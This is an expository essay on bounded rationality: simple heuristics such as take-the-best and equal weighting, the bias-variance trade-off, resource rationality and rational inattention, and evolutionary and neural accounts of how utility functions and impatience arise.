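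The programme's best-known rule is take-the-best. In *Reasoning the Fast and Frugal Way*, Gigerenzer and Goldstein (1996) tested it on the question of which of two German cities has more people. Someone who has heard of only one of the cities picks that one. Someone who has heard of both considers one clue at a time, starting with the most reliable, and stops at the first clue that favours one city. A clue's reliability is called its validity. For example, among pairs in which only one city has a team in the top football league, the city with the team is larger 87% of the time, so the clue's validity is 0.87.

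Suppose that neither city is the national capital or has ever hosted a major exposition, the two most reliable clues, and that they differ as follows:

| Clue | Validity | City A | City B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Team in the top football league | 0.87 | yes | no |
| On the Intercity rail line | 0.78 | no | yes |
| State capital | 0.77 | no | yes |
| University | 0.71 | no | yes |

Take-the-best stops at the football-team clue and picks A, whereas someone who counted the clues would pick B. If the clues were independent, B would be the better answer by odds of about four to one, because three fairly good clues together outweigh one very good one. Take-the-best cannot allow for the combined weight of the weaker clues.

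Gigerenzer and Goldstein simulated people with many different levels of knowledge and asked them about all 3,403 pairs of the 83 largest cities. Take-the-best gave the right answer 65.8% of the time, using an average of 5.9 of the 20 available facts about each pair. Multiple regression, which gives every clue a weight and adds up the results, was right 65.7% of the time.

This result is weaker evidence for take-the-best than it seems. A rule that tried the clues in random order was right 64.7% of the time, and simply counting the clues in a city's favour was right 65.6% of the time, so almost any sensible rule would have done well. Much of the accuracy also came from recognition. When the simulated people had heard of only one city in a pair, it was the larger one about 80% of the time, and two methods that sometimes picked the unknown city scored only about 62%. When Gigerenzer and Goldstein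 made those two methods follow recognition as well, they did about as well as the others. The contest also did not test prediction, since the regression had used the true populations to set its weights.

Jean Czerlinski, Gigerenzer and Goldstein ran a better test in 1999, reported in a chapter of the ABC Research Group's book, using 20 data sets on subjects such as homelessness and school drop-out rates. When they fitted and tested each method on the same data, regression got 77% of the comparisons right and take-the-best 75%. When they fitted each method to half of the data and tested it on the other half, take-the-best got 71% right, counting 69% and regression 68%.

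Ortmann and Spiliopoulos (2023), in *Ecological rationality and economics*, describe three conditions under which a rule like take-the-best loses nothing to a method that weighs and adds the clues. In each case, looking at the remaining clues could not change the answer:

- Each clue has more weight than all the less important ones together, as with weights of 8, 4, 2 and 1.
- One option is better on every clue.
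- One option stays ahead when the clues are counted from the most important down. With three clues, an option that has the first and third beats one that has only the second, for any weights that fall down the list.

The pair of cities in the table meets none of these conditions, but many real pairs meet at least one. In 2013, Özgür Şimşek looked for these conditions in 51 real data sets. In the median data set, a rule of this kind did as well as a linear rule in about 90% of cases.

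### Treating everything equally

An even simpler rule gives every piece of information the same weight. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bounded Rationality*, the psychologist Robyn Dawes predicted whether couples were happy by subtracting how often they fought from how often they made love. Of 30 happily married couples, only two fought more often than they made love, while all 12 unhappy couples did. Equal weights often predict better than regression weights when data are scarce.

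The financial version, often called the 1/N rule, is to divide money equally among the available assets. The main alternative is Harry Markowitz's method, which finds the portfolio with the lowest risk, measured as the variance of its return, for a given expected return. To use it with 50 assets, an investor has to estimate 50 average returns, 50 variances and 1,225 covariances.

In *Optimal Versus Naive Diversification* (2009), Victor DeMiguel, Lorenzo Garlappi and Raman Uppal compared equal division with 14 versions of the optimising approach on seven sets of monthly returns. For each month, they estimated what each version needed from past returns, usually over the previous ten years, and recorded how its portfolio did in the next month. None of the 14 versions consistently beat equal division on the Sharpe ratio, which is the average return above a safe investment divided by its standard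 deviation. They calculated that the standard method would need about 3,000 months of data to beat equal division with 25 assets, and about 6,000 months with 50.

The main problem is that average returns are hard to estimate. Suppose one share returns 9% a year on average and another 7%, both have a standard deviation of 20 points, and they move independently. Over ten years, the 7% share will have the higher average return about 41% of the time. An investor who trusts the record will often put most of the money into the wrong share.

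Later researchers have narrowed this result. Mark Kritzman, Sébastien Page and David Turkington argued in *In Defense of Optimization* (2010) that estimates from short recent periods had produced implausible forecasts. When they used longer records, or estimated only risk and not returns, optimised portfolios did better than equal division. Chris Kirby and Barbara Ostdiek (2012) showed that the original study's design had pushed the optimised portfolios towards extreme positions, and that simple strategies which moved money towards less volatile assets could beat equal division. Jun Tu and Guofu Zhou (2011) combined equal division with an optimised portfolio, and the mix usually did better than either alone. Equal division therefore seems to be a good alternative to optimising in a way that treats rough estimates as exact.

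### Why ignoring information can help

Statisticians split the average squared error of a prediction into three parts:

error = bias² + variance + noise

Bias is how far a method's average prediction is from the truth. Variance is how much its predictions would change with a different sample of data. Noise is the randomness in the outcome, which no method can remove. Simple rules tend to have more bias and less variance than complex ones.

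Suppose that a bakery has two branches, which sell 105 and 95 loaves a day on average, with a standard deviation of 20. The owner doesn't know the averages and wants to predict tomorrow's sales at the first branch. After three days, the owner could use that branch's own average, which has no bias and a variance of 400/3, or 133. The owner could also ignore the difference between the branches and average all six figures. This prediction is 5 loaves too low on average, which adds 25 to the error, but its variance is only 400/6, or 67. The total is 92, so ignoring which branch the figures came from gives the better prediction. (The noise adds 400 in both cases.)

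The advantage disappears with more data. After eight days both methods have an error of 50, and after 30 days the branch's own average has an error of 13, against 32 for the simple rule. The advantage also disappears if the branches are very different. If one sold 40 more loaves than the other, the branch's own average would be better from the first day. A simple rule therefore does better under uncertainty only if its assumption is roughly true.

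Gigerenzer and Henry Brighton argued in 2009 that the trade-off between bias and variance explains why a mind can do better with a collection of biased, specialised heuristics. Their argument has a gap, because the split into bias and variance applies to squared errors. The contests with German cities counted only right and wrong answers, so a poor estimate of a city's population mattered only if it put the two cities in the wrong order. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, bias and variance multiply in such cases instead of adding up. Pedro Domingos worked out a more general version of the split in 2000, but a simple rule that gains under one measure of error won't necessarily gain under the other.

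### Heuristics as strong beliefs

The bakery owner can also combine the two averages. After three days, the best estimate starts from the average of all six figures and moves about a quarter of the way towards the branch's own average. Its error is 85, compared with 92 for the overall average and 133 for the branch's own. After eight days, when the two simple methods tie at 50, the best mixture is halfway between them and has an error of 37.5. A Bayesian would say that the owner starts with a prior belief that the branches are similar and revises it as figures come in. An owner who always averages everything acts as if certain that the branches are the same.

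Paula Parpart, Matt Jones and Bradley Love generalised this point in *Heuristics as Bayesian Inference under Extreme Priors* (2018). They proved that take-the-best and counting clues give the same answers as Bayesian methods with infinitely strong prior beliefs, and that ordinary regression is the opposite extreme, with no prior belief. Some of the methods between these extremes did better than both the heuristics and regression in every simulation. They concluded that heuristics succeed because their assumptions fit the environment, and that giving a clue less weight is better than ignoring it.

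This is a serious objection to the claim that ignoring information is an advantage in itself, but heuristics still have a practical advantage over the methods in between. To calculate the best mixture, the bakery owner would need to know how much the branches differ, and an owner who knew that would have little left to estimate. In practice the owner has to guess the strength of the belief or learn it from data, which takes effort and introduces new errors. A person who cannot do the sums in their head may still do best with the heuristic.

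### Who picks the rule?

A heuristic that suits one problem can fail badly on another, so a person with several heuristics has to know which to use. Lichtenberg and Şimşek found in 2016 that for almost every data set they tried, some simple rule predicted well, but no single rule did well on all of them. A researcher can find the best rule by running them all on the data, but a person who has to act first must choose a rule without those results.

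Take-the-best also requires the person to know which clues are most reliable. To work this out in the contest, someone would have to know the populations already and compare 3,403 pairs of cities on nine clues. Using the clues in random order lowered accuracy by only about one percentage point there, so a rough idea of the order may be enough. On problems where the order matters more, the rule saves effort only for someone who has already learnt the order.

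People can learn which rule works from feedback. Jörg Rieskamp and Philipp Otto (2006) asked people to judge repeatedly which of two companies was more creditworthy. For some people, take-the-best was usually right, and for others, weighing all the information was usually right. Over many rounds, both groups moved towards the rule that worked for their set of companies. People also pick up regularities in their environment without feedback. For example, large prizes are usually unlikely, as in horse races and lotteries. Christina Leuker and colleagues found that the relationship between prizes and probabilities that people had seen earlier influenced their choices between gambles, even when the probabilities were printed in front of them. Feedback is most useful when it comes quickly and often, which it doesn't for most decisions about pensions, careers and houses.

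The philosopher Kim Sterelny raised a different objection in 2003, arguing that heuristics would do badly against opponents who adapt, because catching a liar is harder than catching a ball. Hertwig, Leuker and colleagues (2022), in *Studies in Ecological Rationality*, answer with a computer tournament that Leonidas Spiliopoulos and Ralph Hertwig ran in 2020. It tested ten strategies in two-player games with simultaneous moves, across 969 environments that differed in the number of available actions, the degree of conflict between the players and how many of the payoffs they could see. Level-1, one of the simple strategies, picks the action with the highest average payoff, as if the opponent chose at random. If one action yields 9 or 0 depending on the opponent and another yields 5 or 6, a Level-1 player picks the second, because it averages 5.5 and the first averages 4.5.

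Rules like this did well compared with the Nash equilibrium, the strategy that game theory recommends. A Nash strategy is sure to be the best reply only if the opponent plays the equilibrium too, and many games have several equilibria. Sterelny's worry still applies to cases like his liar, because the tournament consisted of single encounters. In a long relationship, an opponent has time to learn which rule a person follows and exploit it.

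### Putting a price on thought

Other researchers accept that people use heuristics but think that optimising can explain which ones. Falk Lieder and Thomas Griffiths (2020) call their approach resource rationality. They judge a procedure h by

value of h = expected utility of the choice it leads to − expected cost of using it

and predict that people will use the procedure with the highest value that their minds can carry out.

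For example, suppose a café owner wins $1 for correctly guessing whether the next customer wants tea or coffee. The owner has no idea what share of customers drink tea and can ask passers-by what they prefer, at a cost of 2 cents of effort each. Someone who knew the true share would guess right 75% of the time on average. The results of asking a few people and going with the majority are:

| People asked | Correct guesses | Average winnings after costs |
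|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50.0 cents |
| 1 | 66.7% | 64.7 cents |
| 3 | 70.0% | 64.0 cents |
| 5 | 71.4% | 61.4 cents |

The best procedure is to ask one person and copy the answer. An observer who ignored the cost of asking would call this careless. If the prize were $10, the owner should ask nine people. *One and Done?* (Edward Vul and colleagues, 2014) similarly shows that people who must make many decisions in a limited time often do best by basing each on very few samples.

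Resource rationality shares a weakness with Becker's model. Becker could explain any missed opportunity by a hidden cost, and a researcher who can freely choose the cost of thinking can make almost any heuristic look optimal. To test the theory, the researcher has to measure that cost separately or predict how behaviour will change when the stakes do. The students in Nairobi partly fit the theory, because they worked longer for a very large bonus, although their answers hardly improved.

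A deeper objection is that finding the best procedure itself takes effort. To discover that one question is enough, the café owner would have to work out the table, and that effort would be worth far more than the few cents at stake. The owner could first decide whether the table is worth working out, but that decision also takes thought, and so on without end. The statistician Leonard Savage raised a related worry in 1967. Under expected utility theory, someone betting on a distant digit of π should calculate it, even if the effort outweighs the prize. Savage suspected, but could not prove, that including the cost of thinking in the theory would lead to paradox. Simon had already argued that one cannot speak of an optimal amount of searching, because "the behaving organism does not in general know these costs".

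Some defenders of optimising reply that a person doesn't need to solve the problem of choosing a procedure, because evolution, culture or learning has already solved it. This is another as-if argument, and it needs evidence that one of these processes did find the best procedure. A second reply is based on a mathematical result. Barton Lipman showed in 1991 that under certain conditions the chain of decisions about decisions settles down, so a theorist can treat it as one large problem. This makes the theory consistent but doesn't help the café owner choose a procedure.

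The most practical reply is that a rough choice of procedure often loses very little. The owner who asks three people instead of one loses less than a cent, just as the house seller lost little by asking for $260,000. The regress hardly matters when many procedures are nearly as good as the best, because people can pick one by habit, but it is a real problem when a bad choice would lose a lot. Simon's own answer was to stop looking for the best procedure and adjust the aspiration level with experience. Sometimes a satisficer does not need to know the cost of further search. A chess player who finds a forced win, for example, gains nothing by looking for another.

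### Do people pay the right amount of attention?

Rational inattention, whose best-known form Christopher Sims introduced to economics in 2003, applies the same idea to information. People cannot attend to everything, so they choose what to notice according to what it is worth to them. In Sims's version, people have a fixed amount of attention and decide only how to divide it. In later versions, they can also increase the total through more effort, as they can by working longer hours.

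Caplin, Martin and colleagues (2026), in *Testing Capacity-Constrained Learning*, devised a test of whether attention is fixed and applied it to an experiment by Mark Dean and Nathaniel Neligh. People saw 100 red and blue balls, split 49 to 51, and had to say which colour there were more of. A correct answer raised their chance of winning a prize by between 5 and 95 percentage points. People were right 67% of the time for 5 points, 71% for 40, 72% for 70 and 75% for 95. If their attention were fixed, they could have looked at the 5-point screens as they looked at the 40-point screens and earned an average of 3.55 points instead of 3.34. They did not, so their attention must have grown with the reward.

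Caplin and colleagues found the same pattern when people counted balls or picked out the most common shape. The exception was judging the size of an angle, where higher pay made no clear difference. People may need very little effort to reach the limit of what they can see in such a task.

Dean and Neligh's participants also passed a weaker test, which requires that they could not have gained in total by swapping their ways of looking between the reward levels. Their choices therefore fit the idea that people weigh the value of attention against some cost. They do not fit the cost that economists most often assume, which is proportional to the amount of information as Claude Shannon defined it. With that cost, the chance of a right answer in this task would be

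e^(r/κ) / (1 + e^(r/κ))

where r is the reward and κ is the price of attention. If κ is chosen to give 67% at 5 points, the formula predicts more than 99% at 40 points, against the 71% that people achieved. Dean and Neligh also rejected this cost, and found that a more flexible one fitted better.

These tests leave open whether people know how limited their attention is. To find out, Bronchetti, Kessler and colleagues (2023), in *Is Attention Produced Optimally?*, offered 2,306 online workers a bonus of $3, $4, $11 or $12 for completing a survey that would open days or weeks later, and asked how much they would pay for three reminder emails. With the smaller bonuses, the reminders raised the completion rate by 29 percentage points, so each extra dollar of bonus should have made them worth about 29 cents more. People's willingness to pay rose by only 7 cents. With the larger bonuses, it should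 have risen by 16 cents per extra dollar but rose by 2. Bronchetti and colleagues estimated that people underestimated the effect of the reminders by 84%.

They compared changes in willingness to pay, rather than its level, because some people dislike reminders and might sensibly pay little for them. That dislike should be the same whatever the bonus, so it cannot explain why an extra dollar of bonus changed willingness to pay so little.

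People made the same mistake in a third experiment, which did not test memory. In it, 1,465 people looked at a set of sums and said whether more of them were right or wrong. Some could pay for a shorter version with fewer sums to check, and others for a clearer version in which nearly all the sums were right or nearly all were wrong. The shorter version raised accuracy by 19 percentage points and the clearer one by 26, so willingness to pay should have risen by about 19 and 26 cents for each extra dollar of reward. In the first block of tasks, it rose by 10 cents for the shorter version and did not rise at all for the clearer one. In the second block, after people had tried both the original task and the easier version they were offered, it rose by 3 cents for each version. For the shorter version, the decline came mainly from people who had learnt that they did at least as well on the long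 version. They seem to have taken a few lucky results as proof that they did not need help.

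## Why would natural selection produce anything like a utility function?

Some defenders of optimising say that people need not work out the best way to decide, because evolution has already done it for them. They then need to explain why selection would give an animal preferences, when a fixed response to each situation might seem simpler. Moths, for example, manage with something close to a fixed response of flying towards light. The economist Arthur Robson argues that preferences benefit animals whose surroundings change faster than their genes can. *The Biological Basis of Economic Behavior* (Robson, 2001) builds on Ken Binmore's comparison between natural selection and the owner of a firm.

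### Inherited goals, local knowledge

An owner who cannot watch the daily business ties the manager's pay to profit and leaves the decisions to the manager, who knows more about them. Natural selection is like the owner and the animal is like the manager, though this is only a metaphor, since selection plans nothing. The genes that shape an animal's likes and dislikes have been selected over many generations, so those likes carry information about what was good for its ancestors, but not about where the fruit is this week. An animal that inherits its goals and works out for itself how to reach them can use both this inherited information and what it learns about its surroundings.

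Robson and Robalino (2025), in *Biological Foundations of Economic Behavior*, illustrate the point with a forager who needs a mixed diet. Suppose the forager's rate of producing offspring depends on the square root of fruit times meat. This year, an hour's search for fruit succeeds 80% of the time in the valley and 20% on the hill, while an hour's hunting succeeds 10% of the time in the valley and 40% on the hill. The best plan is to spend half the time looking for fruit in the valley and half hunting on the hill. If the success rates in the two places swap next year, an animal born to follow that plan will produce offspring at a quarter of the rate of one born liking a mixed diet that looks for each food where it is easiest to find.

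Robson adds that utilities take less information to specify than instructions for every choice. An animal that meets foods in pairs could inherit a separate choice for each pair, but 100 foods make 4,950 pairs. If it inherits a utility for each food instead, it needs only 100 numbers and a tendency to take the food with the higher one. This works only if the animal's preferences are transitive.

### Why people want food and not only offspring

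An animal that wanted only offspring could in principle work out that food and sex lead to them. Robson's answer is that no individual has enough offspring to learn this by experience. Robson and Robalino imagine two options. Option A brings one child with probability 1/3 and two with probability 2/3, and option B has the probabilities the other way round. Someone tries each option once, commits to whichever gave more children and tosses a coin if they tie. The chance that this person settles on A is

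(2/3 × 2/3) + ½ × 4/9 = 2/3

The first term is the chance of seeing two children from A and one from B, and 4/9 is the chance of a tie. People born preferring A always choose correctly. Leaving aside children born during the trials, they average 1.67 children and the experimenters average 1.56, so their numbers double relative to the experimenters' about every ten generations. More trials would not help much, because trying each option three times would mean having about nine children and would still lead to the wrong choice 21% of the time.

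People's tastes can also reflect facts they do not know. Rayo and Robson (2012), in *Biology and the Arguments of Utility*, cite evidence that people like the smell of potential mates whose immune systems are compatible with their own, which benefits their children. Hardly anyone who enjoys the smell knows the reason. Rayo and Robson prove that, under certain conditions, an animal makes the best use of its own information and its ancestors' experience if its utility is the number of offspring plus an extra term for each of its actions. The more precise the ancestral information is compared with the animal's own, the more it should influence the choice. A person with this utility function would give up some expected children for more food or comfort. Rayo and Robson point to the fall in birth rates as countries grew richer as striking evidence that people do so.

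Inherited urges can mislead even in the conditions that shaped them. Samuelson and Swinkels (2006), in *Information, evolution and utility*, consider an animal that must accept or refuse an opportunity, such as a meal, and forms an impression of its chance of surviving to breed in each case. It interprets every kind of evidence by the same rule, although some kinds are more reliable than others. In one of their examples, the animal correctly perceives its chance of survival after eating, which is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100%. Its chance after refusing is always one in three, but its impression of that chance is random and equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100%.

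An animal that picks whichever option seems safer will survive half the time. Suppose it also takes a pleasure in eating that counts as much as a 33-point rise in its chance of survival, which is the best size for the pleasure. It will sometimes eat when it should refuse, but its survival rate rises to about 52.5%. With perfect knowledge the rate would be 55.6%. The pleasure corrects the animal's misjudgement in close cases, which are the only ones where a little extra pleasure changes the choice. Its size does not measure how useful eating is on average. If the animal fully understood the benefits of an act, the act would need no pleasure attached.

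Samuelson and Swinkels use this reasoning to explain temptation. They suppose that hunters judge the dangers of a particular hunt fairly well, but that nobody can rule out a famine next year, even after years of plenty. A very strong taste for meat would make people eat any steak in front of them, but it would also send them on hunts they rightly think too dangerous. A moderate taste combined with discomfort at leaving a visible steak uneaten works better, because they don't feel the discomfort when deciding whether to hunt. People with such feelings will find cashews harder to resist on the table than in the pantry. They may sensibly avoid a steakhouse even if they are sure they would order the salad, because they would be uncomfortable refusing the steak.

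Fear can be stubborn for a similar reason. Suppose each crossing of a snake-infested swamp carries a 1 in 1,000 chance of a fatal bite and is otherwise uneventful, while eating a poisonous mushroom kills 2 times in 1,000 and otherwise makes the eater ill. The mushroom is more dangerous on any one occasion, but someone who wrongly thinks it safe will almost always fall ill once and stop eating it. Someone who wrongly thinks the swamp safe will go on crossing it, with a 63% chance of being dead after 1,000 crossings. A fear that persists despite reassurance is therefore more useful for snakes than for mushrooms.

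So an urge that looks foolish need not be a leftover from a past environment, though Samuelson and Swinkels accept that some are, such as the urge to put on fat before winter. But their model predicts little, because it allows opposite patterns and so can fit nearly any urge after the fact. They expect urges to be strongest where the animal's own information is poorest, yet in one of their examples the urge acts only where the information is better.

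### A scale with a limited number of marks

Robson's second argument drops the assumption that the animal perceives its own utilities exactly, because brains are noisy. He compares utility to a voltmeter. If the range is set too high, the needle hardly moves, and if it is set too low, the needle jumps to the stop, so the user has to guess the rough voltage before measuring it.

Suppose an animal compares two fruit trees, picked at random, and can tell only whether each has more or less fruit than some threshold. If one tree is above the threshold and the other below, it chooses correctly. If both are on the same side, it has to guess and is wrong half the time. When a share s of all trees lies below the threshold, the chance of a wrong choice is

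½s² + ½(1 − s)²

This is 41% if s is 0.9. It is lowest, at 25%, if s is 0.5, so the best place for a single threshold is the median tree.

With N thresholds, the trees fall into N + 1 groups, and the animal can go wrong only when both trees are in the same group. The chance of error is half the sum of the squared shares. Equal shares make that sum as small as possible. Two groups with 15% and 5% of the trees, for instance, add 0.025 to the sum, whereas two groups with 10% each add 0.02. The thresholds should therefore be evenly spaced in probability, with a share of 1/(N + 1) in each group, and the chance of error is

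½ × (N + 1) × 1/(N + 1)² = 1/(2(N + 1))

Nine thresholds should lie at the deciles, and they cut the error to one in twenty.

In this model, an outcome's utility is the number of thresholds it exceeds. As the number of thresholds grows, its utility approaches its percentile rank among the outcomes the animal encounters. Robson and Robalino call this utility substantive, meaning it exists as activity in the brain and drives choice, unlike the utility of revealed preference theory.

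Percentile ranks give an S-shaped curve whenever most outcomes are near the middle. If the number of fruits per tree follows a bell curve with a mean of 50 and a standard deviation of 10, going from 50 fruits to 60 raises the rank by 34 points, from 60 to 70 by 14 and from 70 to 80 by only 2. Below 50, each further loss of ten fruits lowers the rank by the same shrinking amounts. The curve resembles the value function of prospect theory, with the typical tree as the reference point, but it has no loss aversion because equal gains and losses from that point change the rank equally.

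If we only count errors, mistaking a tree with 51 fruits for one with 50 is as serious as mistaking a tree with 90 for one with 50. Netzer (2009), in *Evolution of Time Preferences and Attitudes toward Risk*, took into account how much each mistake reduces fitness. Thresholds should still be closest together where outcomes are most common, but rarer regions get more of them than they would if we only counted errors, because mistakes there are larger. If one range of outcomes is eight times as common as another, it should get four times as many thresholds per unit, not eight. The utility function is still S-shaped after this change, but other changes can alter its shape. *Perception, utility, and evolution*, a paper that adds perceptual errors to Netzer's model, finds that the best utility function may then have jumps and flat stretches.

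Applying the curve to gambles requires a further assumption. The animal in the threshold model compares two trees it can see, and a curved scale does not by itself make anyone cautious about risk. Robson and Robalino describe a 2024 model by Netzer, Robson, Jakub Steiner and Pavel Kocourek in which a person makes many noisy observations of a gamble's possible prizes. If the person knows that the prizes differ, they can correct for the scale's distortion and will choose the gamble that pays more on average. They choose as if their utility were curved only if they mistakenly treat the different prizes as a single amount. Anyone who derives risk attitudes from adaptive utility therefore has to explain why people make that mistake.

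If people do average their distorted values, a second distortion, this time of probabilities, may help. Suppose the scale shrinks large gains, so that 100 counts as 10 times as much as 1, and 200 as about 14 times. Someone who used correct probabilities would prefer a sure 1 to a 1% chance of 200, although the gamble is worth 2 on average. If they treated the 1% chance as 10%, they would take the gamble. Herold and Netzer argue that probability weighting may have survived because it compensates for an S-shaped scale in this way. Correcting only the probabilities could then make a person's choices worse.

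### The hedonic treadmill

The best positions for the thresholds differ between environments, so the thresholds have to move. Robson, Whitehead and Robalino showed in 2023 that they can do so by a very simple rule. Whenever an outcome falls between two thresholds, both shift a small step towards each other. The thresholds therefore end up close together where outcomes are common and far apart where they are rare. If the steps are tiny, the thresholds settle almost exactly at the best positions. The animal doesn't need to remember past outcomes or know how likely they are.

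Robson and Robalino simulate this rule with nine thresholds. At first every outcome between 0 and 1 is equally likely, and outcomes exceed 4.5 thresholds on average. Then conditions improve permanently, and the average outcome rises from 0.5 to 0.83. Average utility, the number of thresholds exceeded, immediately jumps to about 7.8. But most outcomes now fall into the top few groups, so the animal chooses wrongly about 14% of the time. As the thresholds shift upwards, the error rate falls back to 5% and average utility returns to 4.5. If people feel this utility as pleasure, the simulation reproduces the hedonic treadmill, the tendency for happiness to return to its old level after circumstances improve.

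A threshold that goes up one step whenever an outcome beats it, and down one step otherwise, settles at the median in a stable environment. If outcomes rise by a tenth of a step each period, the threshold always lags a little behind and 55% of outcomes beat it, while if they fall at the same rate, only 45% do. People with such a scale should like rising incomes for their own sake. Robson and Robalino connect this with a 1993 study in which Robert Frank and Robert Hutchens noted that intercity bus drivers and airline pilots earn more the longer they stay, although their employers have little training to recoup. A taste for growth is one possible reason, but firms may also raise pay with tenure to keep their staff.

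Gary Becker, who had defended the maximising model in the 1960s and 1970s, helped to develop a second model of this kind. *Evolutionary Efficiency and Happiness* (Rayo and Becker, 2005) assumes that happiness has an upper and a lower limit and that people cannot detect very small differences in expected happiness. In the model, a forager chooses an action and then gets a partly random harvest. Happiness guides the forager best if it is a step function, at its upper limit when the harvest exceeds a reference point and at its lower limit when the harvest falls short. The reference point should be close to the average harvest from the best action.

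Suppose a forager's best action yields 50 fruits on average and another yields 48, both with a standard deviation of 10. If happiness rose in a straight line from 0 at no fruit to 1 at 100 fruits, the two actions would differ in expected happiness by only 0.02. If happiness instead jumped from 0 to 1 at 50 fruits, the forager would be happy 50% of the time after the best action and 42% of the time after the other, a difference of 0.08. If the jump came at 30 fruits, both actions would nearly always yield enough, and the difference would shrink to 0.013. Rayo and Becker obtain a smooth S-shaped curve instead of a jump if extreme happiness or misery itself strains the body.

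The reference point should be based on whatever information predicts the harvest. If a person's luck or skill persists from year to year, last year's harvest is a good predictor, so people will get used to what they have. If the weather affects everyone alike, the neighbours' harvest this year shows what was possible, so people will compare themselves with others. When both apply, the reference point is a person's own last harvest plus the change in the neighbours' average. For example, if you gathered 50 last year and your neighbours went from 60 last year to 70 this year, you need more than 60 this year to be happy. If they stay at 70, your reference point next year is this year's harvest, so their gain no longer affects your happiness, whereas most economic models of envy imply that a neighbour's permanent gain hurts for ever.

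### Why people expect to be happier than they will be

David Schkade and Daniel Kahneman found in 1998 that students in Michigan and Los Angeles were about equally satisfied with life, although students in Michigan predicted that people in Los Angeles would be happier. They concluded that people may move to California by mistake. Robson and Samuelson (2011), in *The evolution of decision and experienced utilities*, argue that overestimating future happiness can be useful because it gives people a reason to choose well. After a move, the scale on which people experience happiness has to shift so that they can tell good choices from bad ones in the new place. If they foresaw this shift, they would expect every move to leave them about as happy as before, and they would have no reason to choose carefully between places.

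The argument shows only that this error could have helped people's ancestors leave more descendants. Someone who moves to California to be happier, and is not, has still made a mistake by their own standards. Adaptive utility therefore makes it harder to judge what is good for people. If satisfaction always drifts back to its usual level, satisfaction surveys will understate what people gained from better conditions. *The Evolutionary Foundations of Preferences* (Robson and Samuelson, 2026), a book Cambridge University Press scheduled for September 2026, covers these problems for welfare economics and brings the theory together, with three chapters on adaptive utility and others on impatience, risk and hedonic utility.

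### Evidence from neurons and changing payoffs

William Stauffer, Armin Lak and Wolfram Schultz (2014) offered two monkeys choices between a sure amount of juice and a gamble with equal chances of a larger or smaller amount. The researchers used the sure amounts that the monkeys accepted to work out a utility function for each animal. Both functions were S-shaped, and they correctly predicted choices between other gambles. The researchers then gave the monkeys unexpected amounts of juice and recorded the activity of dopamine neurons. The neurons' firing rates rose with the amount of juice in much the same pattern as the utility function.

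This is direct evidence that the brain represents something like an economist's utility, at least for juice in two monkeys. It does not show that the dopamine activity produced the choices, and neuroscientists disagree about what dopamine does. Schultz stresses its role in learning from rewards, while Kent Berridge holds that it reflects wanting something and is separate from learning and pleasure.

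Other experiments test whether the scale moves. In 1999 Léon Tremblay and Schultz showed monkeys rewards in pairs and recorded neurons in the orbitofrontal cortex, an area behind the eyes. When the monkeys faced their second and third favourites, many neurons fired more for the second. When they faced their first and second favourites, the same neurons fired more for the first and responded to the second as they had to the third. Fifty years earlier, David Zeaman had found a similar effect in behaviour. Rats switched from a small reward to a large one ran faster than rats that had always received the large one, and rats switched from large to small ran more slowly than rats that had always received the small one.

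In *Efficient Coding and Risky Choice* (2022), Cary Frydman and Lawrence Jin gave people a long series of choices between a gamble and a sure amount, and varied which sums appeared most often. People's willingness to gamble responded more sharply to differences between sums they had seen often. They were also faster and more accurate at judging which of two numbers was larger when they had seen those numbers often. In a second experiment, people took more risks when large payoffs were more common. A fixed utility function cannot explain these changes, because a person with one would treat a given gamble the same way whatever sums had come before.

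The evidence for the exact shape of the scale is weaker. In *Optimal Coding and Neuronal Adaptation in Economic Decisions* (2017), Aldo Rustichini, Camillo Padoa-Schioppa and colleagues studied monkey neurons that respond to the value of an offer. These neurons adjusted to the range of values available, but their response within that range was nearly linear, even where the best response would have been strongly curved. In those neurons, at least, the scale does not become steeper where outcomes are common.

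### Where impatience comes from

Robson and Robalino derive discounting from births and deaths. A later child is worth less than an earlier one because the parent may die first and because, in a growing population, a child born later makes up a smaller share of the total. If the population multiplies by λ each year and a parent survives the year with probability S, giving up one child now is worthwhile only in return for at least λ/S children a year later. With 1% growth and 98% survival, that is 1.01/0.98, or about 1.03, a discount rate of about 3%. If food turns into children in the same way at each age, the same rate applies to food.

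Over the 1.8 million years of human evolution, however, population growth must have averaged close to zero, which leaves only the death rate, perhaps 2% a year, to account for impatience. Many estimates of people's impatience are nearer 5%. Robson and Samuelson suggested in 2008 that rare disasters could explain the difference, because a risk shared by a whole population reduces its growth by more than an equal risk that strikes people separately. If survival risks affect every age group equally, the discount rate equals the rate at which the population would grow if nobody died. Birth rates among the Ache, a hunter-gatherer people of Paraguay, would give about 5.5% a year. Keeping such a population from growing in the long run would require, for example, a 5% chance each year of a catastrophe that killed half of it. Because the birth rates come from one people and the catastrophe risk is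 chosen to make long-run growth zero, the calculation shows only that a rate of 5% is possible.

This explains discounting at a steady rate, but not present bias. One explanation of that, which Robson takes from work by Melissa Bateson and Alex Kacelnik, is that animals treat a single choice as if it would recur and compare rewards per unit of time. If the next choice always comes 4 seconds after a reward, four pellets after a 2-second delay come to 4/6, or 0.67 pellets a second, while six pellets after 6 seconds come to 6/10, or 0.6. With 20 seconds added to both delays, the six pellets give the higher rate, 0.2 against 0.15. The animal would change its mind as the rewards drew near, just as people do with $100 today and $110 tomorrow.

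### One function or many mechanisms?

Jack Vromen, a philosopher of economics, accepts that evolution bears on economic behaviour, but argues in *Why the Economic Conception of Human Behaviour Might Lack a Biological Basis* (2003) that a set of separate mechanisms may fit biology better than a single utility function. Hunger, fear and sexual interest could each have their own triggers and effects on behaviour. The argument about foragers shows why an animal should have goals, but not why it should weigh them all on one scale.

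Robson could reply that an animal often has to trade one goal against another, as when the best fruit is near a predator, and that a common scale would help it do so consistently. There is some evidence for a common scale in the brain, since pleasures as different as food and music seem to activate similar circuits. But a fixed order of priority, such as fleeing first and eating later, would also settle many conflicts. The evolutionary models also do not always lead to the economist's utility function. In Samuelson and Swinkels's account, a steak that nobody orders makes the salad less attractive, so people's choices can break the rule that their ranking of options should not depend on what else is on offer.

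Gigerenzer and his colleagues, unlike Robson, argue that selection would have produced simple heuristics instead of maximising. In *Gigerenzer's Evolutionary Arguments against Rational Choice Theory* (2011), Armin Schulz concluded that their case depends on facts about the human past that nobody has, such as which decisions mattered most and how much time and effort different ways of making them took. The same lack of evidence weakens Robson's argument, which also depends on how fast conditions changed and how finely a brain could measure with limited resources.

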